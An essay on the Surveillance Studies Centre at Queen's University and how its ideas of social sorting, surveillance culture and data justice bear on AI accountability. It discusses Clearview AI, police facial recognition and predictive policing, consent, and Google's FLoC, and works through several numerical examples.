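# The Surveillance Studies Centre at Queen's University and its influence on AI accountability debates

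## The Centre and its definition of surveillance

The Surveillance Studies Centre was a research centre at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario. Its members studied how governments, companies and police forces gather and use information about people. The sociologists David Lyon and Elia Zureik started it in 2000 as the Surveillance Project. It became a centre in 2009 and closed in 2022. Lyon directed it for most of that time. He and his colleagues argued that the loss of privacy is only part of the harm surveillance can do. An organization with data on many people can divide them into categories and treat each category differently, for example by letting most travellers through airport security but stopping those on a no-fly list.

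Much of the public argument about AI concerns decisions of this kind. Supporters of algorithmic accountability want those who build or use automated systems to explain them, answer for their effects and remedy the harm they cause. Three ideas from the Centre's work are relevant to this demand. Social sorting is the use of personal data to place people in categories that determine how organizations treat them. Surveillance culture is the everyday habits and beliefs through which people accept, join in or resist surveillance. Data justice, a term Lyon took up from other scholars, is fairness in how data makes people visible and in how organizations represent and treat them. All three ideas rest on an unusually broad definition of surveillance.

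### Projects and closure

David Murakami Wood, the Centre's last director, wrote in a blog post, *The Surveillance Studies Centre, 2000-2022*, that it began in the sociology department and later became a centre of the whole arts and science faculty. According to the magazine University Affairs, the project became a centre in 2008, when it received a large grant; the formal opening followed in 2009. Lyon and Murakami Wood were among the five scholars who founded the journal *Surveillance & Society*, so the Centre and its academic field developed together.

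The Centre's money came mostly from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), a federal funding agency. The first project listed on the Surveillance Studies Centre's *Beyond Big Data Surveillance* page is the Globalization of Personal Data (2003–2007), which studied how personal data cross borders, with special attention to security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Next came The New Transparency: Surveillance and Social Sorting (2008–2015), which *Watching Big Brother* (2008) describes as a seven-year, $2.5 million project. *Surveillance Studies Centre awarded $2.5 million SSHRC grant* (Craig, 2015) reports that SSHRC gave the same amount to its successor, Big Data Surveillance. The Centre dates that project to 2015–2020, while *Data surveillance accelerated by pandemic* (Klassen, 2022) dates the research behind its final report, *Beyond Big Data Surveillance*,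 to 2016–2021. Two smaller projects ran in the last years: the *Screening Surveillance* short films and *Deeper Learning*, a study of marketing and personal data.

Murakami Wood gives two reasons for the closure. The Centre depended on grants and had no large one in prospect to pay its two longstanding staff members, and it was too small to qualify as a centre under Queen's new rules. He and the incoming deputy director, Alana Saulnier, spent a year looking for a way to keep it going. They considered a merger within Queen's and a centre shared between universities, and proposed a virtual centre. This is one party's account, and Murakami Wood plainly wanted the Centre to survive, but he describes an administrative and financial failure and does not allege hostility to the research.

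The work continued at the University of Ottawa, where Murakami Wood moved in 2022 and directs a research group called the CSS/Lab. Its members include David Eliot, who had contributed to *Deeper Learning*. The university describes the lab as having its own program and does not present it as the Centre's successor.

### *Transparent Lives*

The Centre's best-known attempt to reach readers outside universities was *Transparent Lives* (Bennett, Haggerty and colleagues, 2014), which eleven researchers wrote together as part of The New Transparency. *Transparent Lives* set out to show Canadians how much organizations could see of their lives, and how this affected the way those organizations treated them. Its intended readers were legislators, journalists, civil liberties groups and teachers, as well as the general public.

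They organized it around nine trends:

- Surveillance was expanding into routine parts of life, including childhood.
- The demand for security was driving much of it.
- Public and private agencies were becoming harder to tell apart, as governments sought data from commercial databases.
- The line between personal and other information was blurring.
- Phones and other mobile devices were revealing where people were.
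- Surveillance practices were spreading across borders.
- Sensors were moving into cars, buildings and homes.
- The body was becoming a source of data, through fingerprints, DNA and facial recognition.
- Social media were making it normal for people to watch one another.

A growing imbalance connects the trends. Bennett and colleagues wrote that as people became more transparent to organizations, organizations became less transparent to them. One of their examples was Facebook's tool for suggesting whom to tag in a photograph, which gave ordinary users access to the world's largest facial-recognition system but no control over the algorithms that classified people for different treatment. This argument is close to a case for algorithmic accountability, and it was made before that term was common in Canadian politics.

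The public was less alarmed by some kinds of sorting than the researchers were. In surveys from 2006 and 2012, more than half of Canadians opposed singling out visible minorities at airports, but more than half accepted loyalty programs and the sale of marketing profiles. Bennett and colleagues replied that few citizens understand how disadvantages accumulate for people whom advertisers and service providers reject, and that pollsters have trouble asking about it. That may well be right, but a poll cannot establish it, and they could have given the same reply to almost any level of public contentment.

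### What counts as surveillance

In a 2007 textbook, Lyon defined surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" in order to influence, manage, protect or direct people. He still used this definition fifteen years later in *Surveillance* (Lyon, 2022), an encyclopedic article on the concept. *A Report on the Surveillance Society* (Ball, Lyon and colleagues, 2006), which he, Murakami Wood and three others wrote for Britain's data protection regulator, uses a slightly different version and gives the fullest explanation of the separate words. In the report, surveillance is *focused* because it gets down to details, usually about identifiable people, *systematic* because someone plans it and carries it out on a rational schedule, and *routine* because it happens while people go about their ordinary business.

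*Attention* covers listening and electronic tracking as well as watching. It is also the term that fits automated systems least well. Lyon concedes in the 2022 article that a system can make people visible by building profiles from scattered data, without any operator attending to them. The boundary of *personal details* is also unclear. In August 2006 the internet company AOL released twenty million search queries for research, supposedly without identifiers, but Ball and colleagues note that it took only moments to start connecting them with names.

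The list of purposes separates surveillance from idle curiosity, such as a neighbour's chance glance through a window, which meets almost no part of the definition. A supermarket that records each purchase on a loyalty card in order to influence the next one meets every part. Ball and colleagues added that the purpose must be justifiable by some publicly agreed goal. This condition is odd, since a secret police force may pursue goals that no public ever agreed to. Lyon's wording avoids the problem by listing purposes and leaving open whether anyone approves of them.

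Lyon traces the concept through four stages.

1. *Observation* is the literal watching of bodies, by the watchman in the city or the foreman on the factory floor.
2. *Sorting* places people in categories by background and behaviour, so that an organization can treat them as members of a group. Universities and immigration officials, for example, may rank foreign students by how desirable they seem as immigrants.
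3. *Digitization* moves attention from bodies to data. The organization now deals with fragments of a person, which it reassembles as a consumer, an employee or a patient.
4. *Dataveillance*, a word the computer scientist Roger Clarke coined in 1988, is the continuous collection and analysis of data across all these settings at once, as search engines and social media platforms practise it.

Each stage depends on the one before it, because sorting needs some observation and today's sorting runs on digital data. The stages are better read as layers than as periods, because sorting is much older than computers. Lyon points to the records that officials kept of plague victims in the seventeenth century, which let them treat groups differently. Bennett and colleagues add a Canadian case from 1940, when the government used punch cards and tabulating machines to decide who was available for conscription,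 and classed German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Indian residents, among others, as ineligible. Critics of AI who object to automated classification are therefore objecting partly to a practice that predates the technology. Machine learning adds scale, and inferences that people cannot easily see or check.

Surveillance can be clarified by comparing it with spying and monitoring. Spying always involves secrecy and implies an enemy or a competitor, whereas much surveillance happens in full view, such as at a border or a checkout. Monitoring, which means regular checking and reporting, is harder to distinguish from surveillance. It can apply to things, such as the air in a workplace, but when it applies to employees, the same practice can go by either name. In Lyon's 2025 revision of *Surveillance*, the difference lies in what people ask about the practice. Those who call it monitoring mostly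 ask whether it works, while those who call it surveillance ask who gains power over whom.

### Is the definition too broad, or too neutral?

The definition covers loyalty cards, tax files and hospital records, so it may seem to exclude nothing. Lyon made this problem worse in 2022 by allowing that surveillance can extend to population groups, and even to birds and viruses. The phrase "personal details" can perhaps cover groups, if the data originally came from individual people, but it cannot cover birds or viruses.

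He answers that the breadth is deliberate. Surveillance is an "umbrella concept", and narrower words such as tracking and profiling name parts of it. The tools are also much the same across policing, marketing and public health, so a separate vocabulary for each would hide what they share. Lyon made a similar case to Canadian members of Parliament, in testimony recorded at openparliament.ca, with the Public Health Agency's use of large datasets as his example.

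This reply works for research, because scholars who reserve the word "surveillance" for detectives trailing suspects will miss the systems that affect the most people. It works less well for law, because a category that covers nearly all administration does not help a regulator decide where to begin. The definition excludes attention that is random, purposeless or unconcerned with people, but it does not identify which surveillance is harmful. Identifying harm requires a further test, such as whether the sorting is fair, and data justice is an attempt to supply one.

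The other dispute is about whether surveillance is bad by nature. Some theorists think it cannot be benign because of its ties to military power, profit and colonial rule. On this view, a neutral definition weakens criticism by putting an epidemic register and a secret police file under the same term. Lyon grants that the history of surveillance seems to justify its dubious reputation. But he holds that it is always a social practice, which people can criticize and change, and that some of it, as in public health, can serve the common good. The term comes from a French word meaning "to watch over", which can be an act of care as well as control.

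Bennett and colleagues say that surveillance can produce good or bad outcomes but is "never neutral", since every new practice shifts the balance of power between individuals and organizations. A hospital may save lives with its patients' records and still gain power over those patients. If so, it has to account for how it uses that power, even when the results are good. This seems to be the definition's most useful contribution to debates on AI, where defenders of a system often point to its accuracy or benefits as though these answered every complaint.

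### Commissioners and campaigners

Canada's privacy commissioners are the officials closest to these questions. They are independent federal and provincial officers who oversee compliance with privacy law. The federal office dates from 1977. Commissioners investigate complaints, publish their findings and speak out on legislation. For example, Ontario's commissioner, Ann Cavoukian, publicly attacked Bill C-30, a federal bill that would have made internet providers give police subscriber data without a warrant. More than 145,000 people signed a petition against the bill.

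Canada's privacy regulators differ in their power to compel companies. The federal law on commercial data, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act of 2000, requires companies to obtain consent before they collect, use or disclose personal information. As Parliament passed it, the act let the federal commissioner investigate and make recommendations, but not fine companies or order them to stop. Someone had to go to the Federal Court for a binding order. Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta gave their own regulators the power to issue orders.

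Commissioners face a more fundamental limit because they enforce privacy law, and a practice can obey that law and still do harm. Bennett and colleagues give the example of Ontario's welfare system, which from 1997 used new verification procedures to recheck claimants' eligibility every twelve months. Nobody suggested that the agencies broke privacy law when they shared information, yet researchers documented discrimination, especially against single mothers. Complaints are also an imperfect remedy because, as Ball and colleagues observe, a person first has to know that something is wrong, then identify what it is and find out where to complain. Someone whom an algorithm has ranked lower may never learn that anything is wrong.

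The Centre nonetheless worked closely with these offices. In 2005 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada gave the Surveillance Project $49,972 to study technologies that track people's location. The commissioner, Jennifer Stoddart, saw little public awareness or debate on the subject. Queen's University's *An eye on personal data* (2016) announced another grant, for research on wearable devices in workplaces, and a third grant supported *Deeper Learning*. The federal office was also a partner in The New Transparency and Big Data Surveillance. British Columbia's commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, joined Big Data Surveillance and told University Affairs that she expected it to identify new approaches to policy and legislation.

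The regulators gave the researchers money and access to people who enforce the law, and received studies of technologies that were only starting to spread. Taking funds from an institution while writing about its limits carries an obvious risk, though the only grant of known size was tiny compared with the millions from SSHRC.

The Centre's ties with campaigners went back just as far. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), a coalition of Canadian civil society organizations, formed in 2002 to watch over civil liberties in the "war on terror". Lyon writes in *The ICLMG and Surveillance Studies at Queen's University* that its first national coordinator, Roch Tassé, approached the Surveillance Project within a few years. The case of Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, showed the need for such work. Because of faulty surveillance information, American officials detained him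 in New York in 2002 and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured.

Tassé took part in early research projects and workshops. His successor, Monia Mazigh, worked with the Centre on The New Transparency, and Tim McSorley, who followed Mazigh, became a partner in Big Data Surveillance. McSorley and a colleague, Xan Dagenais, wrote a chapter on popular resistance to government surveillance for one of the project's books, and the coalition contributed to the 2022 final report. Another campaigning organization, the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, joined the same project, according to its *BC Civil Liberties joins major research project on surveillance*.

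Lyon says the ICLMG kept the research grounded, and believes the research in turn strengthened the coalition's campaigns. He also claims "a real impact" on the regulation of platform companies, on popular resistance to them and on the search for other ways of handling data. Lyon is an insider, and he wrote this account to congratulate the ICLMG on its twentieth anniversary. The joint workshops and publications are easy to confirm, but the claim about regulation is much harder to assess because he names no law, ruling or company policy that changed as a result.

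## Social sorting, facial recognition and predictive policing

The view that surveillance harms people by classifying them is older than the Centre. Oscar Gandy, an American communication scholar, set it out in *The Panoptic Sort* (1993). Gandy described how companies and government agencies used records of people's purchases, payments and dealings with officials to identify them, sort them into classes and assess what each class was worth to the organisation. As a result, some people got good offers, while others got poor ones or none. The title alludes to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching.

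Lyon gave the idea its usual name in *Surveillance as Social Sorting*, a collection he edited in 2003, three years after the Surveillance Project began. Gandy had concentrated on the marketplace, but Lyon's contributors also wrote about identity cards, street cameras and genetic testing. Lyon argued that in all these settings organizations were assigning people worth or risk in ways that affected their chances in life. In 2025 he still credited Gandy with noticing this early. He also distinguished social sorting, which divides people into groups as the plague records did, from the Panopticon, which makes inmates feel watched. This distinction makes Gandy's title slightly misleading.

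So the Centre did not originate the idea. It supplied a name and a much wider range of cases.

### The argument in steps

The case against social sorting runs as follows:

1. An organization uses personal data to place people in categories.
2. The category decides how the organization treats them.
3. The burdens of that treatment fall more heavily on some groups than on others.
4. A system can therefore do wrong even if its data are accurate and it invades nobody's individual privacy.

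A list sorts people in Lyon's sense only if someone acts on it, so the link between category and treatment is partly a matter of definition. It still takes evidence to show that a particular system affects decisions, because officers may ignore its output, and it always takes evidence to show that the burden falls unequally. Lyon writes that sorting has "a demonstrable tendency" to create or worsen the vulnerability of some groups, especially people on low incomes, but this may be true in general without being true of a given police tool.

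The conclusion also depends on the moral premise that an unfair distribution of burdens is wrong in itself, even without any error or intrusion. Anyone who accepts this has to take group harm seriously. Group harm is harm to people as members of a category, and it can occur even when no individual is identified. For example, a lender that avoids a whole neighbourhood harms its residents even if it has no records on any of them.

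Accuracy still matters. In *The artificially unintelligent data double*, Lageson (2025) examined American credit scoring, tenant and job applicant screening, and health and welfare systems. Decisions in all these areas often relied on incomplete or mistaken records that people could hardly challenge. Lageson concluded that people must either accept a false picture of themselves or construct one that will pass the screening. Correcting the records would help them, but the screening could still be unfair.

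### Clearview AI and the RCMP

The American company Clearview AI copied more than three billion images from websites without the consent of the people in them. A customer uploads a photograph, and the software returns matching faces with links to where each appeared online. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, bought two licences in October 2019, and its members also used free trial accounts.

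The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts in Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia opened a joint investigation of Clearview in February 2020. A year later they found that the company had broken federal and provincial privacy law. In June 2021 the federal commissioner, Daniel Therrien, published a separate finding against the RCMP in *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward*. Therrien described Clearview's service as mass surveillance that put billions of people in a "24/7" police line-up.

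The RCMP first told the commissioner's office, wrongly, that it was not using Clearview. It then said publicly that its use was limited and mainly for finding and rescuing children who were victims of online sexual abuse. Clearview's records showed hundreds of searches from at least 19 accounts, and the force could not satisfactorily account for the vast majority of them.

Therrien's legal reasoning rested narrowly on section 4 of the Privacy Act, which lets federal institutions collect only personal information that relates directly to their programs or activities. He held that collecting data from a company that had gathered it unlawfully could not be a legitimate activity. The RCMP replied that the act did not expressly require it to check whether the data had been gathered lawfully, and that such a duty would be unreasonable. It nevertheless agreed to improve its training and its checks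 on new technology. According to the RCMP's *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2021), the force had already stopped using Clearview in July 2020, when the company left Canada.

Privacy law was enough to condemn both Clearview and the RCMP, which makes the case awkward for the claim that individual privacy is not a sufficient test. But the finding depended on how Clearview got its pictures, so the same reasoning would not apply to a police force that searches its own mugshots, which come from arrests. The finding also did not establish whose faces officers had searched for or what happened to those people afterwards, which a study of social sorting would have had to establish first.

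Clearview has kept fighting in court a 2021 order from British Columbia's commissioner to stop offering its service in the province and to delete images collected from residents without their consent. *Canadian Lawyer* notes that Clearview had agreed in an Illinois lawsuit to stop acquiring residents' facial data and to block searches of it. Clearview told the commissioner that it could not do the same for British Columbians, but did not explain why. It mainly argued that the provincial law could not apply to it. Energeticcity.ca's *Clearview AI loses B.C. appeal of findings over facial recognition privacy breaches* (2026) reports that the province's Court of Appeal rejected this argument in February 2026. Clearview then asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal. The court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026)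 listed no decision as of June 4.

An Alberta judge upheld that province's order in 2025 and found Clearview's mass collection of facial data unreasonable. But the judge also held that Alberta's definition of "publicly available" information unjustifiably restricts free expression, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Clearview AI Inc v Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. The Alberta commissioner's office listed an appeal for October 9, 2026. Clearview's challenge in Quebec was still undecided when the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* reviewed the cases, after the British Columbia appeal. In Britain, Clearview is contesting a fine by arguing that its technology does not monitor behaviour, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

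The Canadian disputes have centred on jurisdiction, consent and free expression. An order to delete the images would protect everyone in the database equally, whether or not police had searched mostly for members of one group.

### The 2020 open letter

On July 8, 2020, while the investigations were under way, the ICLMG and the digital rights group OpenMedia wrote to Bill Blair, the minister of public safety. Their letter, *Ban on use of facial recognition surveillance by federal law enforcement* (2020), asked for a ban on the use of facial recognition by federal police and intelligence agencies, a public consultation, and clear laws on the technology. Another 29 organizations and 46 individuals endorsed it.

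David Murakami Wood signed as one of the 46 and listed his position at Queen's. Neither the Centre nor Lyon signed, but several of the Centre's associates did, including Roch Tassé, the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association and Valerie Steeves, one of the editors of *Transparent Lives*. Tim McSorley, who signed for the ICLMG, also spoke at a launch the Centre co-hosted for a book edited by Lyon and Murakami Wood.

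These ties make influence plausible, but the letter's 21 footnotes contain little evidence of it. The campaigners cited news stories, other campaigns, the federal privacy commissioner and a parliamentary committee. They cited nothing by the Centre and did not use the term "social sorting".

Their best-known evidence was a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which newspapers reported in December 2019. It found that facial recognition falsely identified African-American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white faces. ICLMG's announcement, *Open Letter*, extended the range to Indigenous faces and attributed it to "leading technology". The figure is now dated because it describes algorithms from 2019, and even then the gap varied greatly between algorithms. A police force that buys a system in 2026 needs test results for that product on images like those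 it plans to use.

Lyon's evidence of racial bias in facial recognition also comes from outside the Centre. He cites a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru to show that such systems tend to misidentify women of colour. But they tested software that guesses a person's gender, a different task from matching one face to another.

The campaigners' objections went beyond error rates. The ICLMG argued that even unbiased facial recognition would threaten freedom of assembly, expression and movement. Lyon also held that accuracy is not enough, but he was worried about organizations ranking people, while the ICLMG was worried about people feeling watched.

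### Equal error rates, unequal watchlist

Several Canadian police forces now use facial recognition to compare images from investigations with the mugshots they hold. Edmonton's police went further in December 2025, when they began a trial of body cameras that compared the faces of people near officers with a watchlist of about 7,000 names. The effects of a watchlist depend heavily on how people get onto it.

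Suppose police scan 100,000 passers-by who are not on the watchlist, 90,000 from group A and 10,000 from group B. The system wrongly flags 0.01% of group A and 0.1% of group B, which gives 9 false alerts for A and 10 for B. Group B makes up a tenth of the people scanned but accounts for more than half of the false alerts.

The vendor then improves the software until the error rate is 0.01% for both groups. False alerts fall to 9 for A and 1 for B, in proportion to the groups' sizes, and the system would pass an audit of its error rates.

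Now suppose that 100 people on the list also walk past, and the system recognizes them all. Police compiled the list from past stops, and for years they stopped members of B far more often than members of A who behaved the same way. As a result, 40 of the 100 come from B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passers-by not on the watchlist | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| False alerts at the original error rates | 9 | 10 |
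| False alerts at equal error rates | 9 | 1 |
| Correct alerts from the watchlist | 60 | 40 |

All 100 alerts are correct, but about one in 250 members of B sets one off, compared with about one in 1,500 members of A. This sixfold difference comes from the earlier stops, so improving the software will not remove it.

In real systems, false matches are most common between people of the same sex and similar ancestry, so a list with many faces from group B would tend to push that group's false alerts up again. The example also assumes that the two groups behave alike. If they did not, part of the sixfold difference would be due to conduct, and only evidence about the original stops could show how much.

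### Predictive policing

Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved, so it too depends on what police have recorded. The fullest Canadian investigation is *To Surveil and Predict* (2020), which Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, produced with the university's International Human Rights Program. The two groups sent freedom-of-information requests to police forces, drew on earlier research, and assessed the tools against Canada's constitution and international human rights law. Some forces claimed privilege, produced no records or asked for exorbitant fees, so the report's inventory of police tools is probably incomplete.

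Citizen Lab distinguished tools that forecast places, tools that assess people, and surveillance tools that gather and process data without forecasting anything. It found all of these in Canada:

- Police in Vancouver and Saskatoon confirmed that they were using or developing predictive tools to guide their work.
- Calgary's police used software to analyze social networks, a technique that can also help to single out individuals as risks.
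- Many forces used or were considering licence-plate readers, facial recognition or software that searches social media.
- The Ontario Provincial Police and the Waterloo regional force may have been unlawfully intercepting messages in private chat rooms.

The researchers concluded that drawing unbiased inferences from historic police data was "in all likelihood, impossible". They called for a moratorium on tools that process such data in bulk until a judicial inquiry had reviewed them. They also argued that a forecast from group statistics can never justify detaining a particular person. This resembles Lyon's complaint that categories decide how people are treated, but Citizen Lab reached it through constitutional law. Its study covers the tools police had and what the law should allow, but does not measure whether any Canadian force stopped or arrested people unevenly because of a forecast.

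Citizen Lab also warned that biased police data may create feedback loops, in which software rates people from historically disadvantaged communities as higher risks because of past bias. Something similar can happen with places. For example, suppose two districts have equal crime, but police send 60 patrols to one and 40 to the other, and each patrol records one offence. Software that allocates patrols in proportion to recorded offences will send 60 and 40 again the next year. The new records will seem to confirm the forecast, and nothing in the data will show that the districts have equal crime.

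The gap in this example stays the same size. It would grow if police overreacted to the records, for instance by moving ten more patrols each year to the district with more recorded crime. It would shrink if some records came from victims' reports. If half did, and those reports were evenly split between the districts, patrols split 60 to 40 would produce records split 55 to 45. If patrols then followed those records, the next year's records would split 52.5 to 47.5, and the imbalance would keep halving each year. The loop should therefore distort forecasts of burglary, which victims often report, less than forecasts of drug offences, which police mostly find by looking. This assumes that victims in both districts are equally willing to call the police.

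Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, though it still allows forecasts about places alone. In Canada, the visible developments of 2026 concern surveillance tools. Montreal's police confirmed in August that they had used a camera that records licence plates and vehicle characteristics for later searches, but would not say where (The Canadian Press, *Montreal police confirm use of licence-plate camera in targeted investigation*, 2026). Vancouver's police are adding licence-plate recognition and six drones (Global News, *Drones, licence plate recognition, part of Vancouver police's new tech*). Edmonton's police use AI software to follow what residents say online, and say it helps them gather feedback and improve public trust (Boothby, *Edmonton police using AI tool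 to monitor public's social media*, 2026). These tools can add to the data police might later use to forecast crime and compile watchlists, though they do not forecast crime themselves.

### When is sorting unfair?

Every large institution sorts people. Emergency departments treat the sickest patients first, and tax offices look hardest at suspicious returns. A critic can fairly object that the concept of social sorting covers all of this and gives no threshold beyond which sorting becomes unfair. Auditors can at least measure differences in risk between groups. In the watchlist example, they would find that a member of group B originally ran ten times the risk of a false alert, and that the improved software removed the difference.

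The objection is right about the threshold, but it underrates the choice of what to measure. An audit that counted only errors would miss the sixfold difference in correct alerts. Lyon's argument gives a reason to count correct alerts too, because it concerns how people end up being treated. Lawyers and regulators have given better answers to the separate question of how large a difference is tolerable. Citizen Lab appealed to equality law, which addresses disproportionate effects on protected groups. The privacy commissioners' 2021 draft guidance required police to show, with evidence, that they had a specific need for facial recognition and that the intrusion was no greater than that need justified.

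*Dark Matters* (2015), by the Black studies scholar Simone Browne, begins the history of surveillance with slavery, whereas earlier histories usually began with Bentham's prison or the computer. Its examples include the branding of captives and the lantern laws of eighteenth-century New York, which made enslaved Black and Indigenous people carry a light after dark unless a white person was with them. Browne argues that surveillance not only sorted people by race but also helped to establish who counted as Black and what the consequences were. If so, an analysis that takes its categories as given misses part of the injustice. The watchlist example has this weakness because it starts with groups A and B without considering how people came to be grouped that way.

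The criticism fits the early work on social sorting, which mostly treated race as one of several grounds of discrimination, better than it fits the Centre as a whole. Elia Zureik, the Centre's co-founder, wrote a book on Israel's colonial project in Palestine, and *Transparent Lives* described how Canada classified residents by origin in 1940. Lyon now cites Browne and treats colonialism, racialization and surveillance as inseparable, but only in half a sentence. His history of the concept, which goes from the watchman to the plague register, the factory and the search engine, still doesn't mention slavery.

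## Surveillance culture and the limits of consent

In *The Culture of Surveillance* (2018), Lyon turned from social sorting, which organizations do to people, to what people do themselves. They post photographs, wear fitness trackers and look up strangers, and a few wear clothes meant to confuse cameras. Lyon calls these habits and the beliefs that go with them surveillance culture.

Lyon's article *Surveillance Culture* (2017) divides the idea into imaginaries and practices. Surveillance *imaginaries*, a term he adapted from the philosopher Charles Taylor, are shared understandings of what it means to be visible to others. They include the belief that an employer may be looking at one's Facebook page, and a sense of how to respond. *Practices* are what people then do. They may respond to surveillance, by refusing a loyalty card or encrypting messages, or initiate it, by fitting a dashboard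 camera or tracking their own heart rate. Beliefs and practices reinforce each other. For example, a driver who thinks a camera is prudent buys one, and as more drivers do so, filming strangers seems more normal.

Most people comply with surveillance most of the time, which Lyon attributes to familiarity, fear and fun. But he also cites a warning from Kirstie Ball, his co-author on the 2006 report for Britain's regulator, that people who don't resist may still care. For example, a traveller may hate the biometric camera at the airport but hide the feeling to catch a flight.

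### The surveillance state and surveillance capitalism

Lyon thinks the older term "surveillance state" still suits intelligence agencies but leaves out too much. The US National Security Agency documents that Edward Snowden released in 2013 showed that the agency used customer data held by telephone and internet companies. Much of that data came from what ordinary people did online.

Current Affairs' *Putting the 'Capitalism' in 'Surveillance Capitalism'* (2021) quotes Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School, who defined surveillance capitalism as a system in which companies treat people's experience as "free raw material" and turn it into data about their behaviour. In her account, Google learned to link people's online traces to individual users, predict what they would do and sell advertisers the benefit of those predictions. Zuboff has also spoken at Queen's, where she warned that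 the ultimate aim is to change people's behaviour at scale, according to the Smith School of Business' *Don't Buy What Surveillance Capitalism Is Selling*.

Lyon uses Zuboff's term and accepts much of her analysis, but he asks how users' responses affect whether companies succeed in predicting and changing users' behaviour.

### Looping

Lyon's answer relies on an idea from the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued that people often change when experts classify them, so that the classification may stop fitting. Lyon applies this "looping" to surveillance. People who know someone is watching may behave differently, which changes the data the watcher collects.

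Employers, for example, look at job applicants' personal pages, as *Exploring Surveillance Culture*, an essay from the same period as Lyon's book, points out. An applicant who expects this deletes party photographs and adds posts about volunteering. If most applicants do the same, employers come to regard a tidy profile as normal, and someone who leaves the old photographs up, or has no profile at all, looks odd.

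Some evidence suggests that people react this way. Lyon cites a Pew Research Center survey, which found that 34% of Americans who knew of the surveillance programs had taken at least one step to hide information from the government. About 25% had changed how they used phones, email or search engines. These figures are self-reported, and they support only the first half of the loop because they don't show that the agencies' data became less useful.

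### Why consent is not enough

Much privacy law relies on notice and consent, in which a company tells people what it will do with their data and they agree or refuse. This treats disclosure as a decision each person makes about their own information. Looping makes that view hard to sustain, because an applicant with no profile has agreed to nothing, yet employers judge that applicant by a standard that other people's profiles created.

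Someone who shares a photograph with friends has not agreed to let a company draw conclusions from it, although a defender of consent could argue that taking part is a way of agreeing, especially when people enjoy it. People may also have no real choice. The writer in Current Affairs could not avoid Google's services and still take part in society. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada is funding a study of anti-cheat software in games such as *Valorant* and *Call of Duty*. The software can have access to every file and keystroke on a player's computer, and players who refuse to install it cannot play.

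Refusing consent does not always work either. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) used an automated browser to visit 10,000 popular websites every week for six months. The browser was able to refuse consent on about 2,100 of them. On more than 40% of those sites, an outside company still stored a lasting cookie, a small file that can identify the browser later. Grib and colleagues did not examine whether this was illegal, and some of the cookies may have been harmless.

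Consent still has some value, since it gives people a chance to say no. But it is not enough to hold an organization accountable, so the organization should have to justify its use of data even when every user has clicked "accept".

### *Deeper Learning* and federated learning

The Centre's *Deeper Learning* study examined a harder case, in which a company promises to target people without collecting their raw data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada paid $49,407.78 for the work, which ran from June 2021 to March 2022. According to the office's grant record, *Deeper Learning*, the researchers started from the claim that surveillance capitalism was already out of date. They saw marketers turning to AI models and to data that seemed less personal, and asked whether Canadian law could deal with the change.

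David Murakami Wood and Stephen Thomas wrote the report with Kelley McConvey and David Eliot, and the Surveillance Studies Centre dates it to April 2022. The same grant partly funded *Culling the FLoC* (Eliot and Murakami Wood, 2022), a journal article about Google's plan to replace third-party cookies, which let advertising companies follow a browser from site to site.

Google's plan took its name from federated learning, a way of training an AI model without gathering everyone's data in one place. Take a model that suggests replies to emails:

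1. Each phone downloads the current model.
2. The phone trains the model on the emails stored there.
3. It encrypts the changed model and sends it to the company. The emails stay on the phone.
4. The company averages the models from many phones into a new shared model.
5. The phones download the new model, and the process starts again.

A model consists of numbers, so averaging is simple. If one of those numbers starts at 0.50 and three phones change it to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.80, the new shared value is 0.60. Companies often give more weight to phones with more data.

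The method reduces the amount of raw data a company holds, but does not guarantee privacy. As Eliot and Murakami Wood note, several studies have found that an outsider can infer personal information from a phone's changed model. For example, a sharp change in the model's numbers for a rare surname suggests that the name appears in the phone owner's emails.

### How FLoC grouped browsers

Google called its scheme Federated Learning of Cohorts, or FLoC. The Chrome browser would use its user's recent browsing history to assign itself to a cohort of a few thousand browsers with similar histories. Websites and advertisers would see the cohort's number but not the history behind it. Chrome would repeat the process regularly, so people would move between cohorts as their browsing changed.

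The version Google tested used SimHash, an older technique that gives similar lists similar codes, rather than the federated learning its name suggests. Suppose SimHash assigns three numbers to each website: (+1, −1, +1) to a cycling site, (+1, −1, −1) to a bike shop, (+1, +1, +1) to a newspaper and (−1, −1, +1) to a weather site. The browser adds up the numbers for the sites visited, then writes 1 for each positive total and 0 for each negative one. A person who visits the cycling site, the bike shop and the newspaper gets (+3, −1, +1), or 101. A person who visits the weather site instead of the newspaper gets (+1, −3, +1), which is also 101. Both people end up in the same group, although nobody has defined a category of cyclists.

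Google said that FLoC worked at least 95% as well for advertisers as third-party cookies. It had tested groups of five to 5,000 people, according to AdExchanger's *Google releases results from early tests of cohort based advertising*. A larger group hides each member better but gives advertisers less information.

### Sorting without collecting

Eliot and Murakami Wood conceded that removing third-party cookies would be better for privacy, but they rejected Google's description of FLoC as "privacy-centric", mainly because a company could combine a little browsing data with other sources and infer someone's politics or sexual desires. They regarded the inference itself as a breach of privacy, even if the company obeyed the law. They also warned that FLoC's successors could lead to "digital redlining", in which advertisers group Black and low-income users together and offer them payday loans.

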